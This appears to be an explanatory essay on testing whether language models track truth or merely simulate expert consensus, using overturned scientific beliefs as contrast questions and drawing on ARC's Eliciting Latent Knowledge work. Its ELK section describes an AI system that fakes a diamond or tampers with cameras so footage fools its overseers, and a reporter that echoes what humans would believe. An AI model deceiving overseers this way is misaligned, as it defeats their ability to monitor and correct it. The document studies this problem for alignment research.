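# Using overturned scientific beliefs to test whether language models track truth or expert consensus

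## Why a model that knows the truth and one that imitates experts give the same answers

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. A chatbot such as ChatGPT uses these predictions to build its answers one word at a time. People now ask such models about medicine, law and physics, and mostly get good answers. A model may arrive at a good answer by making its own inference about the world or by predicting what a well-informed person would say. Well-informed people are usually right, so both methods lead to the same answer to nearly every question that anyone would think to ask.

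We can use the history of science to distinguish a model that knows the truth from one that imitates experts. On some questions, the experts of a period agreed but were wrong, as later evidence showed. If a model answers such questions in line with the evidence of the time and against the experts, imitation is a poor explanation of its answers.

A *truth-tracker* is a model that answers according to its own best inference about the world from the evidence it has, while a *human-belief simulator* answers as people, possibly the best-informed people, would. A truth-tracker can be wrong, since its evidence may be thin or misleading, and a human-belief simulator is right most of the time. They differ in what their answers depend on, so if the evidence changed but everyone's opinion didn't, only the truth-tracker's answer would change.

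### What text prediction rewards

Developers make a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model works through an enormous body of text and at each point predicts the next word. The penalty for a passage, its loss, is

loss = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

where wₜ is the word in position t (strictly a token, which may be only part of a word) and p is the probability that the model gave it beforehand. With natural logarithms, a word that the model thought 50% likely costs 0.69, and one that it thought 1% likely costs 4.6. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there are often billions, in whatever direction lowers the loss. In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the model further with example answers and ratings, many of them from people, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing it.

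The training formula has no term for truth. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog post for general readers, illustrates this with a broken mirror. A weak model, asked what happens if you break a mirror, may answer that the mirror is broken. A stronger one may answer that you get seven years of bad luck, because sentences that begin this way tend to end that way. Asked directly whether this is true, the same model would probably call it a superstition, because that is how people tend to answer that question. Both answers are reasonable predictions of text. To make them, the model needs some record of what people say, and of which people say it in which settings.

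A model can also predict text better if it represents what is true, because text depends on how things turned out as well as on what its writers expected. A newspaper reports that the favourite lost, or a laboratory notebook records a reading that surprised the person who took it. A model that represented only the writers' expectations would give those sentences a low probability, which would increase its loss. An estimate of the facts, separate from any one writer's beliefs, would help it predict these surprises across thousands of writers who are wrong in different ways.

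That argument is about incentives, and it is less clear how well real models separate what is true from what people believe. Michaelov and Rivière (2026) gave 41 models the false-belief task, a psychological test of whether someone can distinguish where an object is from where a character in a story thinks it is. They found that 34% of the models were sensitive to what the character could know, and that larger models were more so. Stanford University (2025) reported on a test of 24 advanced models with 13,000 questions about knowledge and belief, in which even the strongest models often failed to recognise that a person holds a false belief. So some models can make the distinction, but many do so unreliably. The false-belief task is also an easy case here, because the story states the fact that the character doesn't know.

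Some writers doubt that a language model can track truth at all. An essay in Scientific American argues that models reproduce patterns in text and have no access to the world that the words refer to. Models do get their evidence from text, but a historian of ancient Rome also works mostly from texts and can still reach conclusions that no Roman held. A more precise objection is that a model trained on human writing can hold, at most, a pooled human opinion, weighted by how reliable each writer seems. A model that appeared to track truth would then only be simulating a very well-read person. But human writing also contains measurements, case counts and failed predictions, which can support conclusions that none of the writers drew. Whether models draw such conclusions has to be tested.

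### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit, gave the problem its standard form in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). In that form, the problem is how to train an AI system to report information that it uses for its own predictions but that people cannot check.

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of it, the predictor, takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera would record next. The system searches many action sequences for one whose predicted footage people would rate highly, then carries it out. That sequence might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the footage still appears to show the diamond and satisfies the people watching. But to predict that footage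 correctly, the predictor must have modeled the swap or the tampering.

To extract this information, Christiano and colleagues add a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people are confident of the answer, for instance when a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They then have to hope that it also answers correctly in cases where people cannot tell what the right answer is.

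This training could produce either of two very different reporters. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has inferred about the diamond into human terms. The *human simulator* uses only the footage and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

To make the contrast exact, the report supposes that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The two diagrams can have different variables. The predictor's might have one for every position (x, y, z) in space, recording what is there, while the person's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The direct translator searches the positions for the diamond and sets the person's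 variable to match. The human simulator copies only the footage and the actions into the person's diagram, then uses the person's reasoning to fill in everything else, so it can give wrong answers without aiming to please anyone.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares a direct translator with a human simulator in two worlds with identical camera footage. In the first world the diamond is safe, and in the second someone has hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. When asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the human simulator answers yes in both worlds, while the direct translator answers yes in the first and no in the second.

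A pair like this cannot help in training, because the people who supply the correct answers see only the footage. Both reporters give the same answers as these people on every question the people can answer reliably. The two reporters therefore have the same loss, and the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

Mistakes by the people who supply the training answers make the problem worse. Suppose people consistently get a share ε of N training questions wrong. The direct translator then disagrees with about εN of the training answers, while the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and disagrees with none, so training would favour the simulator. Christiano and colleagues think that enough care might reduce the error rate to something like one in a billion. They set the issue aside because the tie between the two models is already a serious problem without these errors.

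Astral Codex Ten gives the imaginary example of someone training a chatbot by marking its answers to questions about mirrors, pavement cracks and forks in electrical sockets as right or wrong. The marks fit the rule "tell the truth" and the rule "give the answer that would get the most votes on a question-and-answer website" equally well.

An earlier post on the same problem, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, gives another reason to expect the simulator, even when the data contain no errors. A system that already has to predict people can reuse that machinery to answer questions, but it may need new machinery to turn its own internal states into language. This reason should apply strongly to language models, which are pretrained to predict what people write. Christiano and colleagues worry that, as these models improve, it will become harder to tell whether their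 words explain their own beliefs or predict a human's. Some researchers have since looked for the answer inside the model. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023), for example, searches a model's activations for patterns that indicate the truth even when its output is false.

### How the simulator gets better

If a human-belief simulator copied ordinary people, a list of popular misconceptions would be enough to detect it. Language models do well on such lists. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs*, tested several models on 50 popular psychological myths and found that they believed the myths much less often than people do, although prompt wording could sway them.

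A model's rejection of popular psychology myths is decent evidence that it isn't simulating the average person. It is little evidence that the model tracks truth, because psychologists have repeatedly debunked these myths in print, and a model that predicted what a psychologist would say would reject them too. The same is true of old wives' tales and most entries in a book of common errors, because somebody has to know that a belief is false before it can go into the book.

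Christiano and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they looked for training data that would favour the direct translator. Each time they found questions that the human simulator would get wrong, they could describe a better simulator that got them right.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* first considers a reporter that answers questions as an ordinary observer of a vault's camera footage would. To make training penalise this reporter, the paper proposes that a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then supply the answers herself. Suppose the camera software has a hundred discoverable weaknesses. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. An observer thinks of three others, sees no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that copies the observer gives the same wrong answer, so training penalises it.

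A model that imitates people would make fewer mistakes if it copied someone better informed. The report assumes for simplicity that all people share one picture of the world, but it notes that where they know different things, developers could have each person label the cases they understand. A reporter that fits those labels copies whoever knows most about each question. A language model that did this would answer medical questions as a leading physician would and questions about Roman coins as a numismatist would. Questions that a layman gets wrong but a specialist gets right would then no longer distinguish the imitator from a model that reports the truth.

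The next simulator does the best inference it can using human concepts and assumptions about what causes what, rather than copying anyone's actual thinking. In the vault, it checks for all hundred weaknesses and finds number 9. It fails only when the operator's trick is so obscure that the predictor misses it too, in which case the direct translator also fails. For a language model, this means that questions experts had the information to answer but never worked out can't distinguish this simulator from a direct translator. The simulator could report a discovery that no living expert had made while still reasoning entirely within the experts' view of the world.

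ARC's researchers next imagined AI assistants that speed up science, improving people's understanding of the world and letting the operator use tricks that no unaided person would have found. They countered with a simulator that reasons from the best understanding people could reach with the available computing power. But suppose the predictor has learned a fact about transistors, based on physics no human understands, that lets it corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. Only the direct translator would report the tampering. No person could have marked the simulator's answer wrong, so no training set would contain the case.

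### Where the two still part

A human simulator can only get so good, because some inference requires more computation than any computer can do. Christiano and colleagues saw some hope in this. The simulator has to work through the human picture of the world afresh for each question, while a direct translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. If the questions were hard enough, the simulator would either make mistakes that the translator avoids or take much longer, and developers could penalise it for either.

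They also explained why the plan may fail. The simulator only has to answer the questions that people actually ask, and those may never require inference it can't do. A truly intractable question, such as what an encrypted message says, may be too hard for both reporters. Translation also takes more computation as the predictor grows, and past some point it may be slower than simulation. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* tells entrants to assume that a human questioner cannot think of questions that require hard inference from the simulator, but it grants that the designer of a training method might find a way to generate them. It also expresses doubt that better data alone can solve the problem.

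That doubt concerns training, in the worst case that ARC's researchers could construct. Testing a finished model is less demanding, because the tester doesn't have to guarantee that training produces the truth-tracker. The tester only has to find some questions that the two kinds of model would answer differently, and know the right answers. Knowing the right answers is the harder part. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, a proposal for experiments on this problem, ranks questions by difficulty: those that people can answer quickly, those that take careful thought, those where careful people make errors that only a very thorough analysis catches, and those that people never get right. Both kinds of model can do well on the first three groups. Their answers should differ on the last, but nobody can check those answers. The same post raises the concern that good results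 with language models may not carry over to matters that no human knows, because pretraining text contains many correct explanations by people who understand their subject, but no explanations of things nobody understood.

Some questions that the best experts of 1980 got wrong now have well-established answers, so we can grade responses that could not have been graded reliably then. Most doctors at the time attributed stomach ulcers to stress and excess acid, and they thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. A bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, turned out to cause a large share of ulcers. A model simulating the best gastroenterologist of the day would give the wrong cause. A stronger simulator, which reasons as well as it can from the medical assumptions of the time, would quite possibly give the wrong cause too, because those assumptions included the belief that bacteria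 could not live in the stomach. Cases where the experts merely failed to follow their own premises are weaker tests, because the stronger simulator would follow those premises and reach the same answer as a model that knows the truth.

A question about an overturned belief must meet further conditions to distinguish a model that knows the truth from one that imitates experts. The first concerns what the model has read, since a model that has read about *Helicobacter* can name the right cause of ulcers by imitating any doctor now in practice.

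## What a question must be like to tell the two apart

To separate a truth-tracker from a human-belief simulator, a tester needs a *contrast question*, one to which the truth and the experts of the day give different answers. Some notation helps to show what else the question must be like. For any question, let

- T be the true answer;
- Cₜ be the *period consensus*, the answer that most relevant experts gave at date t;
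- Eₜ be the evidence in the text that existed at date t, which includes measurements and case reports as well as opinions;
- K be the model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which its training data should contain no text.

Suppose K falls at date t. The simulator then answers Cₜ. The tracker answers whatever Eₜ best supports, which we can call B(Eₜ). Historians can reconstruct Cₜ from old textbooks and review articles, but nobody can look up B(Eₜ), because it is the outcome of an inference that perhaps nobody made at the time. The tester can look up T, as later science established it, and use T in place of B(Eₜ). That substitution works only if the old evidence really did favour T. Five conditions follow:

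1. The consensus was firm and wrong. Nearly all the relevant experts gave Cₜ, and Cₜ ≠ T.
2. We now know T with high confidence.
3. T was a *recoverable truth*. Someone who weighed Eₜ well would have reached it, so B(Eₜ) = T.
4. The model has not read the correction. K comes before the correction appeared, and nothing later has slipped into the training data.
5. The correct answer was not simply there to copy from a dissenter.

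### Firm errors and settled truths

A right answer is stronger evidence that a model tracks truth when fewer experts held the right view. If 40% of experts already held it, a model that sampled from expert opinion would answer correctly 40% of the time without any inference of its own.

The experts must also have been wrong about a fact, not just using a definition that later changed. In 2006 astronomers redefined "planet" in a way that excluded Pluto, so a model trained on older text makes no factual error when it counts nine planets. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* sets similar conditions for its own examples of bad answers: the model must understand the question, its answer must be unambiguously wrong about something concrete, and it must know better. For old science, a model knows better if it had enough evidence to tell that the experts were wrong.

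The answer key for the truth has to come from a source other than the people a simulator copies, as the labels from the vault's operator did. Later evidence is one such source. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, a talk about models trained only on text up to a chosen date, the AI researcher Owain Evans likewise lists historical data as a source of gold-standard examples, alongside human raters and algorithms that can check an answer. But the later evidence has to be strong, because if today's answer is wrong and the period consensus was right, a tracker that correctly agrees with the old experts is marked wrong.

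### Recoverable, but not already recovered

Old evidence looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. Evans imagines a model with a training cutoff of 1600, before Newton's laws, probability theory and the theory of evolution, and warns that these ideas may be very hard to reach from what people knew then. Even an excellent reasoner with the texts of 1600 might well have given the same answer as everyone else about where species came from. In that case B(E₁₆₀₀) = C₁₆₀₀, and the question cannot distinguish the two kinds of model, even though the consensus was wrong.

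Friedl et al. (2026) use causal influence diagrams to formalize the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and they call a system honest if it accurately reports its beliefs. A language model from 1600 that believed species were fixed, and said so, would be honest by this standard. It would also count as a truth-tracker, but it would fail the test.

The most convincing proof that the truth could be worked out from the available evidence is that somebody did it. But if that person published before the cutoff, the model can copy the answer. This makes it hard to find questions whose answers could be worked out but not copied, and many famous episodes in the history of science will meet only one of these conditions.

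A question can still be useful if the training text contains a dissenter. One letter in an obscure journal, set against hundreds of textbooks, probably won't determine a simulator's answer, though a well-known dissenter might. But a lone dissenter of 1910 may be easier to find in the surviving text than he was in 1910. Evans notes that no old collection of text is wholly free of later information, because what people keep depends on what they care about. Libraries have more reason to preserve and digitise a neglected paper that turned out right than one that turned out wrong.

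One solution is to look for inferences that somebody made after the cutoff from material published before it. *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge* (Swanson, 1989) describes a case in medicine. The information scientist Don Swanson had connected two sets of articles that did not refer to each other, one on the effects of dietary fish oil on the blood and the other on Raynaud's phenomenon, in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes constrict in the cold. Together, the articles implied that fish oil might help Raynaud patients, which nobody had proposed in print. Someone may have thought of it privately, but a language model can't copy a private thought. A model whose training text stopped in 1985, the year before Swanson published the medical argument, would have had the evidence in its training text but not the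 conclusion.

Doctors at Albany Medical College later ran a controlled trial with 32 patients. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* reports a benefit for patients with the primary form, which has no underlying disease, but not for those with the secondary form. At the six- or twelve-week visit, the doctors could no longer provoke an attack in 5 of 11 primary patients who took fish oil, against 1 of 9 who took olive oil. Groups this small are weak evidence for an answer key, since different outcomes in two or three patients could have changed the result.

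Another weakness of Swanson's example is that doctors in 1985 had no firm view on fish oil and Raynaud's, so a model that recommended it would have contradicted nobody. The example is about as good as one could hope for in that the answer could be worked out from the existing evidence and there was nobody to copy it from. But it falls short because experts were not firmly wrong and the correct answer is not well settled. Questions that do well on every criterion are likely to be scarce.

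### Why a current model cannot take the test

Today's chatbots fail the cutoff condition on nearly every overturned belief. For a model with a cutoff in 2026, the tracker answers B(E₂₀₂₆), which is T because E₂₀₂₆ contains the experiments that settled the matter. The simulator answers C₂₀₂₆, which is also T. Both answer that *Helicobacter* causes ulcers, for example, so the score can't be used to tell which of them produced it. A more capable model doesn't help, because the tracker and the simulator would still give the same answer.

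The easiest fix is to tell the model to ignore anything it learned after a given date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and 477 questions from forecasting tournaments, such as who would win an election. Some of the questions had resolved before every model's training cutoff, and others after every cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have forecast both groups of questions equally well. It closed 48% of the gap in accuracy between the two groups.

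The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions, from the last quarter of 2024. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1), so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose cutoff was January 2025, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was September 2024, scored 0.204. But the two did about equally well on questions whose answers could not have been in either model's training data.

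Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem either. When the researchers asked for written reasoning under the same instruction, over 98% of it contained no reference to later events, and the gap remained. Models specially trained to reason referred to later events slightly less often than the others but had a larger gap, 0.097 against 0.067. These figures come from forecasts, so they may not carry over to scientific beliefs. But the instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions and only 33% on politics, and Li and colleagues suspect that heavily covered events are harder to suppress. A scientific correction that appears in every textbook is probably hard to suppress too.

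A tester could instead disguise the question so that the model doesn't recognise it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small experiment of this kind. The researchers gave a 20-billion-parameter model five episodes, three from the history of physics and two they had constructed, and asked which of two rival accounts was a reinterpretation of the existing theory. Guessing at random would score 50%. With the real names in place, the model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials. It scored 48% when the researchers replaced every name but kept the statistics on how well each account fitted the data, and 53% when they removed the statistics too.

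The paper concludes that the model behaved on these episodes as though it were recalling rather than judging. That seems broadly right for the historical cases, but the model's score on the constructed episodes also rose from 25% to 83% when the names were present, so names probably provide hints as well as prompting recall. Disguise can also fail, as it did with relativity, which the model still got right every time because the algebra is recognisable under any labels. Even when a disguise works, the tester has to check that it hasn't removed something a good reasoner would need.

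More drastic repairs change the information a model contains. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes removing a result from a model together with everything that leads back to it, then supplying permitted premises and tools and testing whether the model can derive the result again. If a derivation from those premises is known to exist, the result is known to be recoverable. The proposal depends on thorough removal, which current unlearning methods are far from achieving. Another option is to train a model only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) does this and measures how much information the model has about events after its cutoff instead of assuming it has none.

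Testers who prefer a modern model can use corrections too recent for it to have read, but they need to be careful about K. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), developers publish cutoff dates to tell users where answers become unreliable, and they don't guarantee that the model knows nothing about later events. It may know about events up to a few months after the stated date. The release date is a safer limit, provided that nobody has since changed the model or its standing instructions.

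### What twenty answers are worth

Here is an invented example. A tester has 20 contrast questions, and the answers are independent, so that a right answer to one makes a right answer to the next no more likely. A truth-tracker gets each question right with probability a = 0.6, since it sometimes reasons badly. A human-belief simulator gets each right with probability b = 0.1, since it occasionally picks up a stray minority view. If a model gets k of n questions right, that score is more probable from the tracker than from the simulator by a factor of

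LR = (a/b)ᵏ × ((1 − a)/(1 − b))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This factor is the likelihood ratio, LR. The tester multiplies their prior odds on the tracker by LR to get the updated odds. For 9 right out of 20, LR is 6⁹ × (4/9)¹¹, or about 1,350. A simulator would typically get only two right, so nine is strong evidence for the tracker even though it is less than half.

Now suppose the old evidence supported the truth on only 2 of the 20 questions. On the other 18, the tracker does no better than the simulator. Its average success rate falls to (2 × 0.6 + 18 × 0.1)/20 = 0.15, against the simulator's 0.10. A tracker would now typically get three right, and that score favours the tracker over the simulator by only 1.5³ × (0.85/0.9)¹⁷, or about 1.3 to 1, so the tester learns almost nothing from it.

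The tester may not know which of these situations applies. The last column of the table averages the two ratios, for a tester who thinks both situations are equally likely.

| Right answers out of 20 | Recoverable (60% against 10%) | Mostly not recoverable (15% against 10%) | Either, equally likely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 1,350 to 1 for the tracker | 20 to 1 for the tracker | 680 to 1 for the tracker |
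| 3 | 4,500 to 1 for the simulator | 1.3 to 1 for the tracker | 1.6 to 1 for the simulator |
| 0 | 11 million to 1 for the simulator | 3 to 1 for the simulator | 6 to 1 for the simulator |

If a tester doubts that the truth was recoverable, nine right answers carry half as much weight but still count as strong evidence. The same doubt cuts the weight of a score of zero from 11 million to 1 down to 6 to 1. Even a tester who was 90% sure that the truth was recoverable would get only about 31 to 1 from a zero. A failure is therefore weak evidence unless someone has shown that the truth was recoverable, because a tracker with poor evidence fails in the same way as a simulator.

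A pass has a different weakness, because the ratio compares only the two models in the example and other explanations can produce the same score. If the corrections to eight of the questions had leaked into a simulator's training text, it would also get about nine right. So before trusting a pass, the tester has to rule out leaks, copying, and a general tendency to contradict experts.

The strength of the evidence also depends heavily on whether the questions are independent. Suppose the 20 questions cover five discoveries with four wordings each, and the model gets all four wordings of a discovery right or all four wrong. Eight right answers to independent questions would favour the tracker by about 100 to 1, but here they amount to two successes in five, which favour it by about 3 to 1.

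### The answer key is also a consensus

So far T has stood for the truth, but testers take it from today's textbooks, so the answer key is really C₂₀₂₆, the consensus of 2026. A model that simulates human belief would match that key as well as a truth-tracker would if it predicted what later scientists would say. The test may therefore only show whether a model follows the old consensus or the current one.

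Ordinary mistakes in the answer key are a lesser worry because they change the score only slightly. If today's answer is wrong on 1 of the 20 invented questions, and the tracker would agree with that wrong answer 40% of the time, its expected score falls from 60% to 59%.

Some answer keys also rest on more than opinion. In *Unlearning as Ablation*, the judge would be a program that checks proofs or a hidden set of tests that software must pass. In medicine, curing the *Helicobacter* infection keeps most of the ulcers it causes from coming back, whatever gastroenterologists believe. But people still have to run and interpret the trials, so the objection still applies outside mathematics and programming, though more narrowly.

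A better reply looks at how a model could predict later scientists from old text. It can't imitate what they wrote, because they hadn't written it yet. They hold their present view because of experiments done after date t, and those experiments came out as they did because of how the world is:

T → later evidence → C₂₀₂₆

A model that has only Eₜ must predict the end of this chain without access to the steps in between. The obvious way is to estimate T from the old evidence and work forward. A model that does this has inferred the truth, even if it reports the result as a forecast of what people will say.

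A model might also predict the next consensus by following fashion, without weighing the evidence at all, because old text shows which theories were attracting young researchers and which had only elderly defenders. Fields where expert opinion changed twice offer a partial check. Suppose experts believed one thing in 1900, another in 1930 and a third from 1970 on, and the evidence available in 1900 already favoured the third. A model that extrapolated fashion from 1900 would probably give the 1930 answer, while a model that tracked truth would give the 1970 one.

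Overturned beliefs still cannot distinguish a truth-tracker from the strongest of the vault simulators, the one that reasons from the best understanding people could reach. These two would give different answers only on truths that human science never reaches, and every overturned belief is one that human scientists overturned in terms other people could follow. To show how a trained network might learn more than people could understand, Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could explain to people why a particular protein folds as it does. The explainer might be far more expensive to train, in which case the network would have learned things about biology that people had no practical way to understand.

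## Choosing beliefs that were overturned, and beliefs that survived

Few expert errors meet all five conditions for a contrast question, so a tester has to establish for each case what was published and when, who disagreed, and when expert opinion changed.

### Forty-eight chromosomes

From the early 1920s until 1956, biologists believed that human cells have 48 chromosomes, the threadlike bodies that carry the genes. The correct number is 46. This looks like an ideal contrast question because the answer is a number, experts agreed on the wrong one, and nobody disputes the correction.

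*History and evolution of cytogenetics* (Ferguson-Smith, 2015) traces the mistaken belief that humans have 48 chromosomes. Early counts from slices of tissue ranged from 16 to 38. In 1912 Hans de Winiwarter reported 47 chromosomes in cells from the testis and 48 in cells from the ovary. In 1921 Theophilus Painter found the Y chromosome, which de Winiwarter had missed, and concluded that both sexes have 48. He kept to that number even though he noted in 1923 that his best cells showed only 46. Over the next 33 years at least 40 studies seemed to confirm 48. In 1956 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan grew cells in culture and used the drug colchicine to collect them in mid-division. They swelled the cells in a dilute solution so that the chromosomes drifted apart, then squashed them flat under glass. They counted 46, and two other researchers confirmed it almost immediately.

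A reader in 1950 could have found Painter's remark about his best cells, but would have had to weigh it against decades of published counts, which were themselves affected by what people expected to see. *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* gives the counts that the cell biologist Tao-Chiuh Hsu published in 1952: 48 chromosomes in all four of his skin cells and 91 of his 124 spleen cells, and 46 in only 11 spleen cells. Hsu had discovered the swelling technique by accident, and two other researchers discovered it independently that same year, but according to Ferguson-Smith all three still got the number wrong.

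Anyone who weighed the published data fairly would have answered 48, so a truth-tracker and a human-belief simulator trained on that text would agree. But if a model with a 1950 cutoff confidently answers 46, it probably didn't reason its way there, and the tester should check its training data for later text.

### Continental drift

In January 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then moved apart. He expanded the idea into a book in 1915. Much of his evidence came from other people's published work. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together, and rock formations that stop at one coast resume at the other. Fossils of *Mesosaurus*, a small aquatic reptile that could hardly have crossed an ocean, have been found in both southern Africa and South America. Ice sheets of about the same age left marks in South America,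 southern Africa, India and Australia, which makes far more sense if those lands once lay together near the South Pole.

Most geologists rejected continental drift in the 1920s, partly because the forces Wegener suggested were much too weak to move a continent, as the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys argued. Wegener also believed that Greenland was moving by metres a year, which is hundreds of times too fast. His critics explained the shared fossils by land bridges that had later sunk into the sea. But publications at the time also pointed out that continental rock is lighter than the rock of the ocean floor, so a land bridge shouldn't sink. Around 1930 the British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested a better mechanism than Wegener's, in which slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust carry the continents along.

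So the truth was recoverable, at least in the sense that a careful reader in the 1930s should have taken drift much more seriously than most geologists did. It is harder to say whether that reader should have thought drift more likely than not. The case got stronger in the 1950s, when the magnetism preserved in old rocks indicated that the continents had moved relative to one another. In the 1960s, surveys of the sea floor showed magnetic stripes running parallel to the mid-ocean ridges, as they would if new floor formed at the ridges and spread outwards. By the end of that decade, most geologists had changed their minds. A tester can choose any cutoff between the 1930s and the end of the 1960s, but a later date means that more experts already accept drift as well as that the evidence for it is better.

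Continental drift does badly on the last condition, that the model shouldn't be able to copy the answer from its training text. Wegener's book was famous, and every rebuttal had to restate his claim. Alexander du Toit, a South African geologist, published another book defending drift in 1937. A test could instead ask about a consequence that few if any of the dissenters had spelled out before 1960, such as whether the floor of the Atlantic gets older or younger as you move away from the middle. It gets older, but a model that had only learned to repeat Wegener's claim wouldn't have that answer to copy.

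Geologists who rejected continental drift were right about much else. Laudan (1981) observes in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* that structural geology was a successful science between about 1920 and 1960, despite fundamental mistakes about how the Earth's crust is built. A model that copied those geologists would do well on an ordinary geology exam, and only questions that depend on the sideways movement of continents would reveal that it had copied their mistakes.

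### Bacteria and ulcers

The bacterial cause of peptic ulcers is a more recent case, with far more surviving text. Pathologists had reported spiral bacteria in human stomachs several times since the nineteenth century. But in 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and reported finding none. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, treated ulcer patients with antibiotics from the late 1950s, but little about his work appeared in the major journals. A well-read person in 1980 would have had a few hints that bacteria mattered and one large study against the idea, so it is doubtful that B(E₁₉₈₀) was the true answer.

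In 1983 Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, who worked in Perth, Australia, described stomach bacteria in two letters to *The Lancet*. The next year they reported finding them in 58 of 100 patients who had their stomachs examined, including nearly all of those with ulcers. Trials of antibiotics followed, and in February 1994 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients. The best cutoff for a model's training data is probably in the middle to late 1980s, when the evidence already suggested that the bacteria caused ulcers but most textbooks hadn't changed. However, a model trained on text from that period could also give the right answer by repeating Marshall's claims.

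The wording of the question matters here too. "Does acid cause ulcers?" has no simple yes-or-no answer, because acid plays a part in ulcers, drugs that reduce it help them heal, and painkillers such as aspirin cause many of the ulcers that bacteria don't. A better question is whether clearing the bacteria from the stomach would keep most duodenal ulcers from coming back, which doctors in 1980 would have denied.

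### Putting a date on a consensus

To show that a belief was the consensus of its period, a tester needs records of what experts thought, and every kind of record has some bias. Textbooks show what students learned, but they lag behind research, and authors carry old passages from one edition to the next. Review articles are more current but may represent only their authors' views. Symposium proceedings record arguments, so they can make a field look more divided than it was. For example, the organiser of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists' 1926 symposium on continental drift in New York favoured the theory, but most American geologists did not. Official panels have precise dates, but they tend to meet only after opinion has begun to change. Surveys count how many experts held a belief, which is what the definition requires, but they are rare for most of the history of science.

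Citation counts are easy to collect, but they don't measure agreement because some citations are critical, as Ioannidis (2005) points out in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*. It is better to read the citing articles, as Tatsioni (2007) did for two 1993 studies that credited vitamin E with large benefits for the heart, which large trials later contradicted. Tatsioni sampled citing articles from 1997, before the contrary evidence, 2001, soon after it, and 2005, well after it, and found that some authors kept defending the benefits. A belief can therefore be overturned by the evidence on one date and abandoned by experts on another. The years between are interesting for testing models because the evidence is already strong and many experts haven't accepted it, although the trial reports already state the right answer.

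Another difficulty is that sources may not mention an idea at all. Many medical textbooks from before 1980 never raised the possibility that bacteria cause ulcers, even to deny it, so a tester has to infer a consensus from the causes they gave. Consensus can also vary by region. Geologists in the southern hemisphere, who worked among much of the best evidence for continental drift, were more open to it than those in North America, so a model trained mainly on American text would encounter a firmer consensus than really existed.

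A tester might collect every textbook and review on the subject from the five years before the cutoff, and have two people independently mark each one as affirming the belief, denying it or taking no position. The tester would keep the question only if, say, nine in ten of those that take a position agree. The threshold is arbitrary, but fixing it beforehand prevents the tester from adjusting it to admit a favourite example.

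### Overturned, improved or still in dispute

Scientists have abandoned many beliefs that weren't entirely wrong. Newtonian mechanics appears on one philosopher's list of successful but false theories, yet its predictions about bridges and cannonballs are still accurate. A model with an 1890 training cutoff that used Newton's laws to calculate a cannonball's path would get the right answer. To count as overturned, a belief needs at least one concrete consequence that we now know to be false, and the test question should be about that consequence.

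*Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* makes a similar distinction in medicine between replacing a treatment with a better one and reversing it because it turns out to be useless or harmful. Its example of replacement is the clot-dissolving drug alteplase, which tenecteplase replaced even though doctors were right that alteplase worked. Its example of reversal is a group of drugs, including flecainide, that doctors gave after a heart attack to suppress extra heartbeats. The drugs did suppress them, but a trial showed that more of the patients who took them died. A contrast question would have to ask about deaths, because the doctors were right about the heartbeats.

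### How many reversals medicine offers

Medicine is where researchers have counted reversals most systematically. The counts look like ready-made lists of contrast questions, but they measure different things.

Ioannidis began with 115 articles published between 1990 and 2003 with more than 1,000 citations each. Of these, 49 were original studies of a treatment or preventive measure, and 45 of the 49 claimed that it worked. He compared each claim with other studies that were of similar or larger size, or better controlled. Seven of the 45 claims (16%) were contradicted. Another seven held up only in weaker form, for example because later studies found half the benefit or less. Other researchers replicated 20, and 11 remained largely untested. To check whether highly cited studies fared differently, he matched the 49 studies with 49 less-cited ones from the same journals and years, and found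 no significant difference in the share of claims that later research refuted or weakened.

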